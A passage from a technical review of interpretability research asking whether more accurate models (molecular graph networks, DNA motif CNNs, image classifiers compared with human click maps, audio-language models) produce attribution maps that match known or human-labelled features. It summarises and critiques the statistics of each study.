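Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021) reported a more encouraging result in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, after training four kinds of graph network to detect a benzene ring or a three-membered ring. The networks' AUROC ranged from 0.989 to 0.999, and popular explanation methods consistently beat a random map. Rao and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had found the right features.

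The two studies don't conflict. Rao and colleagues' rules each have one fragment, and McCloskey and colleagues' one-fragment rules all scored 0.97 or more. But the studies also differ in their networks and explanation methods, so a fairer test of rule complexity would hold those constant. Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021), in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, provide one. They used a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a graph attention network (GAT), trained each 80 times per task, and averaged the AUC over atoms:

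| Method | Benzene, GCN | Benzene, GAT | Amine and ether and benzene, GCN | Amine and ether and benzene, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Class activation map (CAM) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

CAM multiplies the network's final description of each atom by the weights of the output layer. It is nearly perfect for one fragment and only modestly better than random for three, so complexity clearly matters even when the method stays the same. (The random map probably gets 0.61 for benzene because a molecule may have several rings, and the scoring takes the best match.)

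The explanation method matters as much. On the benzene task, CAM scores 0.99 and Grad-CAM 0.68 for the same kind of network. Someone with only the Grad-CAM maps might have concluded that the network hardly used the ring.

Rao and colleagues then tested the networks on harder tasks, with labels from chemists' knowledge instead of planted rules, but their conclusions are more favorable than their results support. For liver toxicity, the networks sorted molecules into three classes with an accuracy of 38% to 43%. Always guessing the largest class would score 39%, so they had learned almost nothing. Yet the maps' "attribution accuracy" against known toxic fragments was 0.84 to 0.94. If that measure counts the share of atoms sorted correctly into toxic and harmless, a map that highlights almost nothing would also score well whenever the toxic fragments are small. Rao and colleagues also say that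 the two networks with the best maps, GraphNet and CMPNN, had high predictive performance. That is true of CMPNN, but GraphNet had the lowest AUROC of the four networks at predicting which molecules cause mutations (0.823, against 0.866 for CMPNN).

Their last task used pairs of similar molecules with very different properties, and tested whether the maps highlighted the part that differed. The networks predicted poorly on one of the two data sets, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62, and the maps did poorly across both, with an F1 score of 0.10 to 0.29. Weak predictions and weak maps occurred together, as one would expect, but the tasks differ too much to show that one caused the other.

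### Weaker models with better maps

The networks compared so far are nearly all accurate, so a relationship between accuracy and reliance on the true features would be hard to see. *Benchmarks for interpretation of QSAR models* (Matveieva and Polishchuk, 2021) covers a much wider range. QSAR models predict a molecule's properties from its structure. The study combined seven ways of describing a molecule with four standard learning algorithms and added a graph network, for up to 29 models per task. In three tasks the model had to count atoms. In the others it had to count amide groups (a nitrogen attached to a carbonyl), detect an amide group, or detect a pair of atoms a certain distance apart.

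Matveieva and Polishchuk made each map by removing one atom at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. Their main agreement score was the top-k share, pooled over all the molecules. They measured predictive performance on the counting tasks by R², here the share of the variation in the true counts that the predictions account for.

For counting nitrogen atoms, agreement mostly rose with R², and every model above 0.81 also had an average AUC over atoms above 0.9. But the exceptions across the counting tasks are large:

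| Task | Model | R² | Top-k share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count nitrogens | Random forest, binary atom pairs | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| | Graph network | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Nitrogens minus oxygens | Partial least squares, atom pairs | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| | Gradient boosting, atom pairs | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| | Graph network | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Count amide groups | Support vector machine, small substructures | 0.85 | 0.93 |
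| | Random forest, atom neighbourhoods | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The random forest in the first row uses binary atom-pair descriptions, which list which pairs of atoms a molecule contains and how many bonds separate them, but not how often each pair occurs. A model with that description can use nitrogen as a feature but still struggle to count the nitrogen atoms. Its errors come from how it uses the right feature, so they lower R² without ruining the map.

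Matveieva and Polishchuk conclude that only highly predictive models can reach high interpretation accuracy, though high predictivity doesn't guarantee it. Their own results qualify the first claim, because on the task of predicting the number of nitrogen atoms minus the number of oxygen atoms, every model with atom-pair descriptions had an average AUC over atoms of at least 0.91, although R² was as low as 0.66.

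The graph network, by contrast, predicted as well as any model, but its maps often ranked a neighbouring atom above the right one, such as the carbon in a carbonyl above the oxygen. It probably still relied on the right atoms, at least for nitrogen. Matveieva and Polishchuk made about 300,000 variants of the test molecules for each task by swapping small groups of atoms, and the network's R² for counting nitrogens fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. To explain the maps, they suggest that the removal method may not suit graph networks, or that the network had built complicated features that overlap with the right ones. Removing the carbon from a carbonyl also leaves an oxygen attached to nothing, and the network may be reacting partly to that unfamiliar input.

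### Tasks with more than one copy of the pattern

Detecting an amide group was easy, and every model had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of at least 0.93. More accurate models did not have better maps on this task. Several models with perfect scores had an AUC over atoms of only 0.88 to 0.92, and most of those had a top-k share below 0.5.

The cause is molecules with several amide groups. Removing part of one group barely changes the model's answer when another group can still determine it. The graph network's top-k share was 0.98 for molecules with one amide group and 0.56 for molecules with two. A model that had learned to detect only some amide groups might score better, because removing the one it recognised would change its answer.

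When two patterns are redundant, the top-k share can depend heavily on which one is used as the label. In one counting task, every molecule had equal numbers of nitrogen and oxygen atoms, and the target was half their sum, so a model could get it right by counting either. For one gradient boosting model, oxygen received much more credit than nitrogen. The model's top-k share was 1.0 with oxygen as the label, 0 with nitrogen and 0.98 with both.

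Prediction accuracy and map quality rose together most clearly in the hardest task, detecting a hydrogen-bond donor and acceptor 9 to 10 ångströms apart. Models with atom-pair descriptions predicted best, with balanced accuracy above 0.8 in most cases, and had the best maps, with an AUC over atoms of 0.84 to 0.89. Atom pairs helped with both because they were the only descriptions that recorded long distances between atoms. Accuracy is a useful sign of a good map here because a model without the necessary information does badly at both, although some models with balanced accuracy above 0.7 had maps no better than chance. Even the best model, gradient boosting on atom pairs, placed only 54% of the decisive atoms in its top two and 77% in its top five.

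### Where a network stores a DNA motif

Certain proteins control genes by attaching to short DNA patterns called motifs. In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) planted motifs for 12 of these proteins in random sequences of 200 letters, with one to five motifs per sequence, and trained convolutional networks to identify which proteins' motifs were present. The rest of each sequence is random and almost useless for this task, so a network must use the motifs or parts of them to reach a high AUROC.

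Many biologists inspect such a network by looking at its first-layer filters, the small pattern detectors that scan the sequence. Koo and Eddy checked what share of the 30 filters matched a planted motif. They varied the size of the pooling window, which keeps only a filter's strongest response within each stretch of sequence. They then repeated the comparison on real DNA, using known motifs for the same proteins:

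| Pooling window | AUROC, planted | Filters matching, planted | AUROC, real DNA | Filters matching, real DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 0.7% | 0.918 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% | 0.911 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 13% | 0.907 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97% | 0.903 | 75% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98% | 0.903 | 75% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 92% | 0.903 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88% | 0.889 | 74% |

On sequences with planted motifs, the networks with windows of 1 and 25 had practically the same AUROC, but almost none of the filters in the first network matched the motifs, while almost all of those in the second did. On real DNA, the network with the fewest matching filters was the most accurate.

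Koo and Eddy explain this with two filters that detect the half-motifs CAC and GTG. With a small window, the next layer receives the rough position of each half, so it can distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC. With a window of 20 letters, it receives only the information that both halves are somewhere nearby. The network then can't assemble the motif in later layers, so the first layer has to learn it whole. Koo and Eddy checked this by keeping the window at 2 but shrinking the second layer's filters to a width of one position, which also prevents assembly. The share of matching filters rose from 0.7% to 75%, and AUROC stayed at 0.97.

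A network whose first-layer filters match no planted motif may still rely on whole motifs. In the network with a window of 1, 85% of the second-layer filters matched a planted motif. The match rate measures where the network stores a motif, so a low rate in the first layer is not evidence that the network relies on a shortcut.

### Maps of DNA networks

Attribution maps avoid that difficulty because they take account of the whole network, but an accurate model can still produce a poor map. In *Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics*, Koo, Qian and colleagues found that deeper networks generalised better on synthetic DNA, but attribution methods recovered less interpretable patterns from them. They propose training methods that promote robustness as a remedy. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*,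 Koo and Ploenzke (2021) found that applying an exponential function to the outputs of the first-layer filters consistently made the motifs easier to recover. In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) reported that the amount of spurious attribution varies between models even when they generalise well.

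One source of this variation has a simple mathematical explanation, which Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) set out in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*. A network receives each DNA letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. The four numbers always add up to 1. Suppose f is a trained network, and define another as

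g = f + 5 × (A + C + G + T − 1)

for some position in the sequence. The part in brackets is zero for every possible DNA sequence, so f and g make identical predictions and have identical accuracy. But all four gradients at that position are larger by 5 in g, and its saliency map may show a bright spot there.

Training places no limit on this extra term, because no data ever reveals it. The remedy is to subtract the average of the four gradients at each position:

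corrected gradient = gradient − average of the four gradients.

If the gradients are 5.9, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.9, their average is 5.15, and the corrected values are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The network with gradients of 0.9, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 has the same corrected values.

This hidden dependence can never matter, because a position in a DNA sequence can't hold an extra letter, and no mutation could make f and g disagree. The extra gradient is therefore an error in the map. In the forecasting example, by contrast, a faulty sensor could expose the hidden dependence.

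Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo trained four network designs 50 times each on sequences with planted motifs. The correction consistently and substantially improved agreement with those motifs, on several scores and for four gradient-based methods. It doesn't change the network, so all of the improvement came from the explanation method. Methods that replace one letter with another and record the change in output don't need the correction.

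Reynolds and Pan (2025) planted signals on a much larger scale in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*. They added artificial variants with known effects to genetic data from about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank, then tested how well four attribution methods recovered those variants from networks trained to predict height. Their benchmark compares explanation methods but doesn't test whether more accurate networks have better attribution maps.

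### Time series with several features

Ismail and colleagues found that saliency maps of accurate time series networks often highlight the right time steps, but also highlight nearly every feature at those steps. This is unavoidable for some combinations of network and saliency method.

If a convolutional network's filters read all the features together, the network has one internal description per time step, so a class activation map can give only one score per time step, shared by every feature. For example, if a series has 10 features and 100 steps, and the planted pattern occupies 20 steps of one feature, the best possible map highlights those 20 steps in all 10 features. Only 10% of the map's mass is then on the pattern, however accurate the network is, compared with 2% for a random map. The map still has a high AUC of 0.91 over cells (a cell is one feature at one time step), because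 it ranks the pattern above the 800 cells at other times and ties it with the 180 other cells at the same times.

A network that processes each feature separately can also score each feature separately, which makes the map more precise, but it may lose accuracy. For example, if both classes contain the same two pulses in different features, the class may depend only on whether the pulses occur at the same time. A network that averages over time within each feature before combining the features can't do better than guessing on this task.

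### Results side by side

The agreement scores in this table differ from row to row, so only the ranges within a row are comparable.

| Domain and task | Number of models | Accuracy measure and range | Agreement measure and range | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, 16 binding rules (McCloskey and colleagues) | 32 | AUROC 0.94–1.0 | AUC over atoms 0.60–1.0 | No clear relation; agreement falls with longer rules |
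| Molecules, one fragment (Rao and colleagues) | 8 | AUROC 0.989–0.999 | Better than random maps | Accuracy range too narrow to tell |
| Molecules, amide group present or absent (Matveieva and Polishchuk) | Up to 29 | Balanced accuracy 0.93–1.0 | AUC over atoms 0.82–0.98 | No rise with accuracy |
| Molecules, two atoms at a set distance (Matveieva and Polishchuk) | Up to 29 | Balanced accuracy from about 0.7 to above 0.8 | AUC over atoms from about 0.5 to 0.89 | Rises with accuracy |
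| DNA, planted motifs (Koo and Eddy) | 7 designs | AUROC 0.955–0.973 | 0.7%–98% of first-layer filters match | No clear relation |
| DNA, real sequences (Koo and Eddy) | 7 designs | AUROC 0.889–0.918 | 2%–75% of first-layer filters match | Falls with accuracy |
| Time series, planted blocks (Ismail and colleagues) | 4 network types on 70 data sets | Accuracy above 95% | Often low precision and recall | Not testable, since weaker models were left out |

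## Image classifiers compared with human annotations

Ordinary photographs contain no planted pattern, so checking whether an accurate image classifier relies on the right pixels requires asking people which pixels those are. Two studies that did this for many networks reached opposite conclusions. Jia and colleagues (2021) found that the attribution maps of more accurate networks agreed better with human labels. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) found in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* that some less accurate networks agreed with people more than the most accurate ones did.

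### Seven networks on birds and kahikatea

Jia and colleagues trained seven networks on the kahikatea photographs and on CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The labelled pattern is the expert's outline for the trees but only a box for the birds. They made maps with four methods and scored each map by its AUC over pixels, where a random map scores 0.5.

Accuracy ranged from 50% to 77% on the birds and from 93% to 98% on the trees. Across the seven networks, it correlated positively with average agreement for every method on both collections. The table also gives the correlations recalculated from the published scores without one influential network:

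| Method | Birds | Birds, without AlexNet | Trees | Trees, without DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| BackPropagation | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

With seven networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level (two-sided). Only one of the eight published correlations does, the 0.79 for BackPropagation on the trees. A correlation of 0.52 from seven networks is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.9. All eight correlations are positive, but they come from the same seven designs, so they are far from eight separate confirmations.

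The bird result depends almost entirely on AlexNet, a network from 2012. It classified 50% of the birds correctly, compared with 61% to 77% for the other six networks, and its maps had the lowest agreement by all four methods. AlexNet is a legitimate data point, but without it three of the correlations nearly vanish and the fourth turns negative. The bird data therefore provide little evidence about whether going from 61% to 77% accuracy improves a network's maps.

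The tree result holds up better without DenseNet, the most accurate network in that test. The result's weakness is that the networks were close in accuracy. They classified between 100 and 106 of the 108 test photographs correctly, so a slightly different test set could have changed their order.

The maps also agree poorly with the outlines. The AUC on the trees was only 0.47 to 0.63, and the BackPropagation maps for AlexNet and Inception-V3 scored below a random map, although those networks were right 93% and 95% of the time. The networks may have relied on something other than the trees, but a low AUC doesn't establish this. Suppose a network uses only a tenth of the outlined pixels, and a faithful map gives those pixels all the weight. The other outlined pixels then tie with the background, and the AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Scores like those on the trees could therefore come from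 a network that relies entirely on the trees or from one that hardly uses them.

The choice of attribution method can reverse a comparison between networks. On the bird images, VGG-11 has the best maps of the seven networks by Gradient SHAP (0.65) but the second-worst by each of the other three methods. Since the network is the same, its rank must depend on more than how much it relies on the bird.

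### Fifty epochs of the same network

Jia and colleagues also recorded each network's accuracy and agreement after each of 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, and correlated the two for each network. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.97 on the birds and from 0.36 to 0.80 on the trees.

This comparison holds the network's design constant, so a map can't score better just because the explanation method suits one design more than another. But each epoch starts from the previous epoch's network and adjusts it, so 50 epochs provide much less information than 50 separately trained networks would. Any two quantities that tend to rise during training will also correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated, so even the epoch number would correlate with accuracy.

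A stricter test is to train the same design many times and compare the finished networks. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) did this for networks that classify sets of items, using attention weights as the explanation. It trained networks 100 times with each of the best configurations and found only a mild correlation between accuracy and explanation quality. The items were not photographs, but the result gives reason to doubt that finished networks of one design would show the high correlations seen during training.

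### Choosing a network by its maps

If agreement rises with accuracy, it might help developers choose between networks when they have few photographs to test them on. Jia and colleagues tried this on the kahikatea collection. They used a random 20% of the photographs for training, 10% (about 53) for validation and 70% (about 374) for testing. Of the 50 versions of a network that training produced, one per epoch, they chose the one with the highest value of

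score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × agreement,

with both measured on the validation photographs. Setting α to 1 gives the usual choice by accuracy alone. They repeated the whole procedure ten times for each network design. The test accuracies of the chosen versions were:

| Network | Accuracy alone (α = 1) | Equal weights (α = 0.5) | Agreement alone (α = 0) | Best α for that network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
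| AlexNet | 81.2% | 82.1% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| DenseNet | 82.4% | 82.1% | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Inception-V3 | 82.2% | 82.2% | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.7% | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.4% | 83.7% | 82.6% | 83.7% |
| SqueezeNet | 82.0% | 81.9% | 77.3% | 82.0% |
| VGG-11 | 84.4% | 84.6% | 83.7% | 84.8% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that using agreement consistently leads to more accurate choices, except with SqueezeNet. That holds if each network uses the α that worked best for it on the test photographs, which a developer couldn't know in advance. If accuracy and agreement are weighted equally for every network, the average gain over using accuracy alone is about 0.2 percentage points, or less than one photograph in a test set of 374.

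Even a small real gain might come from breaking ties between epochs with the same validation accuracy. With 53 validation photographs, accuracy can take only 54 values, and many of the later epochs probably share one. Any measure that distinguishes between them could help, such as validation loss, which also reflects the network's confidence, but the published comparison doesn't include it. For AlexNet, outlines for only 10% of the validation photographs, about five, worked at least as well as outlines for the whole set. This suggests that little annotation is needed, but five outlines can't measure agreement very precisely, so the result is also consistent with a crude tie-breaker being enough.

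### Eighty-five networks on the same birds

A larger study of the same birds removes most of the doubt about sample size. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 85 ImageNet-trained networks on the bird photographs, all with the same settings. They scored the explanation maps by average precision against pixel-level masks of the bird, which exclude the background that a box would include. Accuracy and agreement with the masks correlated at 0.93 for maps from LIME and 0.92 for maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

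Many of the 85 networks are variants of a few designs, so there are fewer than 85 independent cases, but chance is no longer a serious explanation. The two explanation methods also work differently, which strengthens the evidence. LIME hides patches of the photograph and records how the output changes, which is close to a direct test of reliance, while SmoothGrad uses only gradients. Some methods tend to highlight whatever is conspicuous, which could raise every network's score because birds often stand out from the background. That alone wouldn't explain why the more accurate networks score higher.

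Each bird photograph has one main object, and Li and colleagues warn that the maps may stop matching the masks in scenes with several. They also included only well-known networks with good performance, and left out the largest ones.

The researchers had no masks for ImageNet, so they compared each network's map with the average map of all 81 networks. More accurate networks were closer to the average, with correlations of 0.81 for LIME and 0.78 for SmoothGrad. This is weaker evidence that accurate networks rely on the object than a comparison with masks would be. If most of the networks used the same shortcut, it would appear in the average map, and a network that also used it would be close to the average.

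### Human clicks on ImageNet

Fel and colleagues had human labels for ImageNet from an online game called ClickMe. A player selects the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object. The game reveals those parts on a blank canvas to a neural network, which tries to name the object as quickly as possible. Each pixel's human score is the share of players who clicked on it. The game covered 196,499 photographs.

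Fel and colleagues compared these click maps with gradient saliency maps for 84 networks. They chose gradient saliency because they could apply it to every network in the same way, with no settings to adjust. For each photograph, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two maps, then averaged the results. To correct for disagreement between people, they divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two halves of the players.

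DenseNet121 had the highest agreement, 38%. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy on ImageNet, 85.8%, but its agreement was only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which had 63% accuracy. Before the division by 0.66, the correlations were about 0.25 for DenseNet121 and 0.15 for ConvNeXt, so even DenseNet121 matched the human annotations only weakly.

Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people's click maps better than a control did. The control is the average of all the click maps, which is brightest in the middle and is the same for every photograph.

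Fel and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off. The evidence for this is that the networks more accurate than DenseNet121 generally scored lower on agreement, including the most accurate one. Their graphs also shade a frontier, which consists of the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and agreement. Among these networks, a more accurate one must have lower agreement, because otherwise it would beat the other on both measures. The frontier would therefore slope downwards even if the two measures were unrelated, so its slope isn't evidence of a trade-off.

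### Recognising objects from fragments

Two further comparisons gave similar results. One used click maps from Clicktionary, an earlier version of the game, with two human players. Clicktionary covers only 200 photographs, but Fel and colleagues consider its maps more reliable.

In the other experiment, which didn't need attribution maps, the researchers took the 200 Clicktionary photographs and revealed between 1% and 100% of the parts that players had considered important, against a background of scrambled noise. They gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether each image contained an animal, and gave the networks the same task. They compared how quickly people and networks became accurate as more of the object appeared. Again, the networks that behaved most like people were not the most accurate.

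This tests the networks directly, so a faulty explanation method can't have caused the result. But it measures something slightly different from the maps. BagNet33, the network closest to people, is designed to classify a photograph from small local patches, so it may cope well with fragments. Fragments surrounded by noise are also unlike anything in ImageNet.

The three comparisons also only partly agree about which networks are most like people. Across the networks, ClickMe scores had a correlation of 0.77 with Clicktionary scores and 0.51 with scores from the fragment experiment. The correlation between Clicktionary and the fragment experiment was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant. The fragment experiment therefore supports the general conclusion that better ImageNet classifiers are not more like people, but it doesn't confirm any particular network's score.

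### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, reviewed this work and extended it to hundreds of networks from a public library spanning a decade of computer vision. Agreement with the click maps first rose with accuracy and then fell. The turning point was an adversarially trained ResNet50, a network whose training included images altered slightly to fool it. Linsley and colleagues say it captured about 50% of the variance in the human maps. They don't explain how this figure relates to the normalised correlations of 2022, so the figures don't show an improvement from 38% to 50%.

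The top network may rank first partly because of its gradients. The review used smoothed gradients, while the 2022 comparison used plain ones. Gradients measure how strongly a network reacts to tiny changes in individual pixels, and adversarial training also discourages strong reactions. An adversarially trained network could therefore have cleaner maps than an ordinary network that relies on the same parts of the photograph.

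Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in recordings from monkeys. As networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, their internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in the monkeys' visual cortex to images better, but as accuracy rose further, the predictions got worse. This result doesn't show whether networks rely on a labelled pattern, but because it doesn't depend on attribution maps, it makes it more likely that the networks themselves have changed.

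Researchers have also used the click maps to separate the effect of training from that of architecture. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of one network. One version learned only to assign the right category, another learned only which images are likely to occur, and the rest mixed the two aims in different proportions. A version with an intermediate mixture agreed best with the click maps. Because the architecture was the same throughout, this result can't be due to a method that happens to suit one architecture. If the finding holds for other architectures, training a network purely to classify doesn't produce the best match with people.

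In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied six vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Two were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and four were foundation models, trained on broader data for many uses. They extracted individual features from each network and asked people to predict where a feature would respond in a new photograph, or to describe it in words. The foundation models were more accurate on ImageNet, but their features were generally harder to understand.

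The study suggests that a network can rely on the right part of a photograph without having features that people find understandable. The networks whose maps overlapped most with the regions people attend to did not have noticeably more understandable features (a correlation of 0.14). Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but their sample of six networks is even smaller than that of Jia and colleagues. The correlations between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 to −0.60. With six networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in either direction to be significant, so the study would have missed a fairly strong negative relationship.

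Thomas Serre co-authored all four of these studies that use human clicks or attention maps, from 2022 to 2026. Their results are consistent, but the evidence for a fall in agreement would be stronger if another group found the same fall using newly collected labels.

### A rise followed by a fall

The opposite findings may come from different parts of one curve, in which agreement with people first rises with accuracy and then falls. The seven networks Jia and colleagues studied date from 2012 to 2016, and DenseNet121, the best match to people in the 2022 comparison, belongs to the newest family among them. If agreement peaks around that point, accuracy and agreement would correlate positively in a study of older networks and negatively in a study of newer ones. The 2025 review found such a curve, and the monkey recordings also fit it.

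The age of the networks is probably part of the answer, but it is unlikely to explain everything. The accuracies are not on the same scale. A network with 75% accuracy on bird species isn't at the same stage as one with 75% on ImageNet, and nobody has worked out where the bird networks fall on the ImageNet curve. Some of Li and colleagues' 85 networks are probably also more accurate on ImageNet than DenseNet121, but the correlation on the birds was still above 0.9.

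### Masks, boxes and clicks

The labels also differ in how much of the object they mark. A mask or box marks the whole object, but people playing ClickMe mostly select the parts that identify it fastest, such as an animal's face or a shovel's blade. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the click maps as favouring the "front" or "face" of an object, unlike masks.

A more accurate network could therefore match the mask better and the clicks worse. Imagine a photograph divided into ten cells. A bird fills four of them, and people click only on the cell with its head. A weak network relies equally on the head and on one cell of background. A better one relies equally on all four cells of the bird. With faithful maps, the shares of attribution mass are:

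| Network | Mass on the whole bird | Mass on the clicked head |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Better | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The better network has stopped using the background, yet its agreement with the clicks has halved.

It isn't clear how much of the ImageNet result this explains. In the examples printed by Fel and colleagues and by Linsley and colleagues, ordinary networks highlight backgrounds and watermarks as well as other parts of the object, which would also lower agreement with a mask. But a few examples are weak evidence about hundreds of networks, and some explanation methods highlight a watermark whether or not the network uses it to tell the classes apart.

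ImageNet includes bounding boxes for many of its photographs, so researchers could score the same maps against both boxes and clicks without collecting new annotations. If agreement with the boxes kept rising while agreement with the clicks fell, the newer networks would probably be using more of each object. If both fell, the networks would be using more of the background, or their maps would be getting worse.

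### Maps that suit some networks better

Gradient maps may also describe newer networks less well. Fel and colleagues tested a vision transformer whose gradient maps reached 28.7% agreement with people, well below DenseNet121. They also made maps for it by attention rollout, which traces how much information each patch passes on through the layers. These maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the clicks. Even if that figure is already normalised, it is as high as the best gradient maps in the study, so the transformer was at least level with DenseNet121 by this method.

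Attention rollout isn't necessarily the more faithful method. When Fel and colleagues trained a transformer to match the click maps, its gradient maps rose to 72.6% agreement and its behaviour on the fragments became more human, but its rollout maps hardly changed. Rollout may therefore miss changes in how a network reaches its decision. It can also pick up artefacts. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) used attention maps to pick out objects, and found that stray bright patches spoiled the maps of DeiT III and CLIP. DINOv2's maps were much better, especially in a version with extra tokens that absorb the artefacts. All three models are transformers, so the basic transformer design can't explain the difference.

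How a convolutional network's maps change with training also depends on its architecture. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) compared 90 saved versions of three convolutional networks, with accuracies from 10% to 80%. As accuracy rose, the Grad-CAM maps became much more concentrated for VGG16 and somewhat more for ResNet50, with no clear trend for a small ConvNeXt. Faithfulness, tested by removing parts of the image, showed no consistent trend with accuracy for any of the three. The study used no human labels, but a more concentrated map can score quite differently against a mask or a click map. Agreement with human annotations could therefore rise with accuracy in one architecture and not in another, for reasons unrelated to which features the models rely on.

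Poor maps can't fully explain the fall on ImageNet. The pattern remained when Fel and colleagues reduced the maps to a quarter or a sixteenth of their resolution, so fine-grained noise in the gradients isn't enough to explain it. The fragment experiment and the monkey recordings showed similar patterns without using maps.

### Useful features that people don't click

The remaining possibility is that the newer networks do rely on other features, and that those features help them classify images correctly. A classifier that distinguishes a thousand categories can gain accuracy from the surroundings, texture or details too subtle for people to notice. A player whose partner has already recognised a dog from its face has no reason to click on the grass, even if the grass makes some breeds more likely.

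Fel and colleagues suggest two explanations for why agreement with human clicks falls as accuracy rises. The networks may have become better than people at recognising the objects in ImageNet, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in the dataset. Linsley and colleagues favour the view that networks have found strategies different from those of primates, which may be valuable for tasks such as analysing medical images. Agreement would fall under either explanation, so click maps can't show which is correct.

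New photographs could expose networks that rely on grass, just as photographs without green pasture would expose the pasture model. If the same dogs appeared on sand, the networks that had gained most from the grass should lose the most accuracy. Testing the 84 networks this way would also show whether low agreement with people predicts which ones fail.

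## Language and audio models, compared with each other and prediction by prediction

The correlations across image networks compare whole networks, using one accuracy and one average agreement score for each. They don't show whether a network's maps match the label better on the inputs it gets right, which is a separate question and can have the opposite answer. Here are invented figures for two models, where mass is the share of attribution on the labelled pattern:

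| Model | Accuracy | Mass, correct predictions | Mass, wrong predictions | Mass, all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.296 |
| B | 80% | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.278 |

Within each model, correct predictions have 0.06 more mass on the pattern than wrong ones, so low mass is a reasonable warning sign for a prediction from either model. But model B is right more often and has less mass overall, so someone who chose between the models by their maps would pick the less accurate one.

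Each comparison has a different confounder. Between models, the explanation method may suit some architectures better than others, as with the image networks. Within one model, some inputs are easier than others. A loud, clear sound is easier to identify and may also receive more attribution, so accuracy and mass could rise together without one causing the other.

### Five audio models and the same sounds

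In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately five models answer written questions about recordings and whether the models rely on the sounds that decide the answers. They built 1,000 ten-second scenes, each with about three short sounds planted over steady noise, and wrote four yes-or-no questions for each scene. Two are about whether a sound occurs (one present, one absent but plausible), one is about the order or overlap of sounds, and one is about how often a sound occurs. The labelled pattern for each question is the planted sounds it is about. A question about an absent sound has no labelled pattern, so it counts only towards accuracy.

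To make a map, they divided the recording into 20 half-second windows, silenced different combinations of them and estimated each window's Shapley value for the model's preference between "yes" and "no".

| Model | Existence | Ordering | Counting | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 73.5% | 31.2% | 42.0% | 55.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 69.8% | 52.1% | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 74.5% | 63.5% | 58.5% | 67.8% |
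| Kimi-Audio | 69.3% | 70.9% | 67.9% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 73.6% | 73.3% | 92.9% | 78.4% |

The five models' accuracy ranges from 55.0% to 78.4%, but their average mass on the labelled sound ranges only from 0.259 to 0.306. Morais and colleagues don't interpret differences below about 0.05, because they could run only about five random orderings of the windows per question. By that standard, the differences in average mass between the models are too small to interpret.

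The accuracy differences come almost entirely from questions about ordering and counting, where locating a sound is not enough to answer. Some of the differences may also come from a bias towards one answer. "No" is correct for 59% of the questions, so a program that always answered no would be more accurate than Audio Flamingo Next. That model's 31.2% accuracy on ordering questions is about what it would get by always answering yes.

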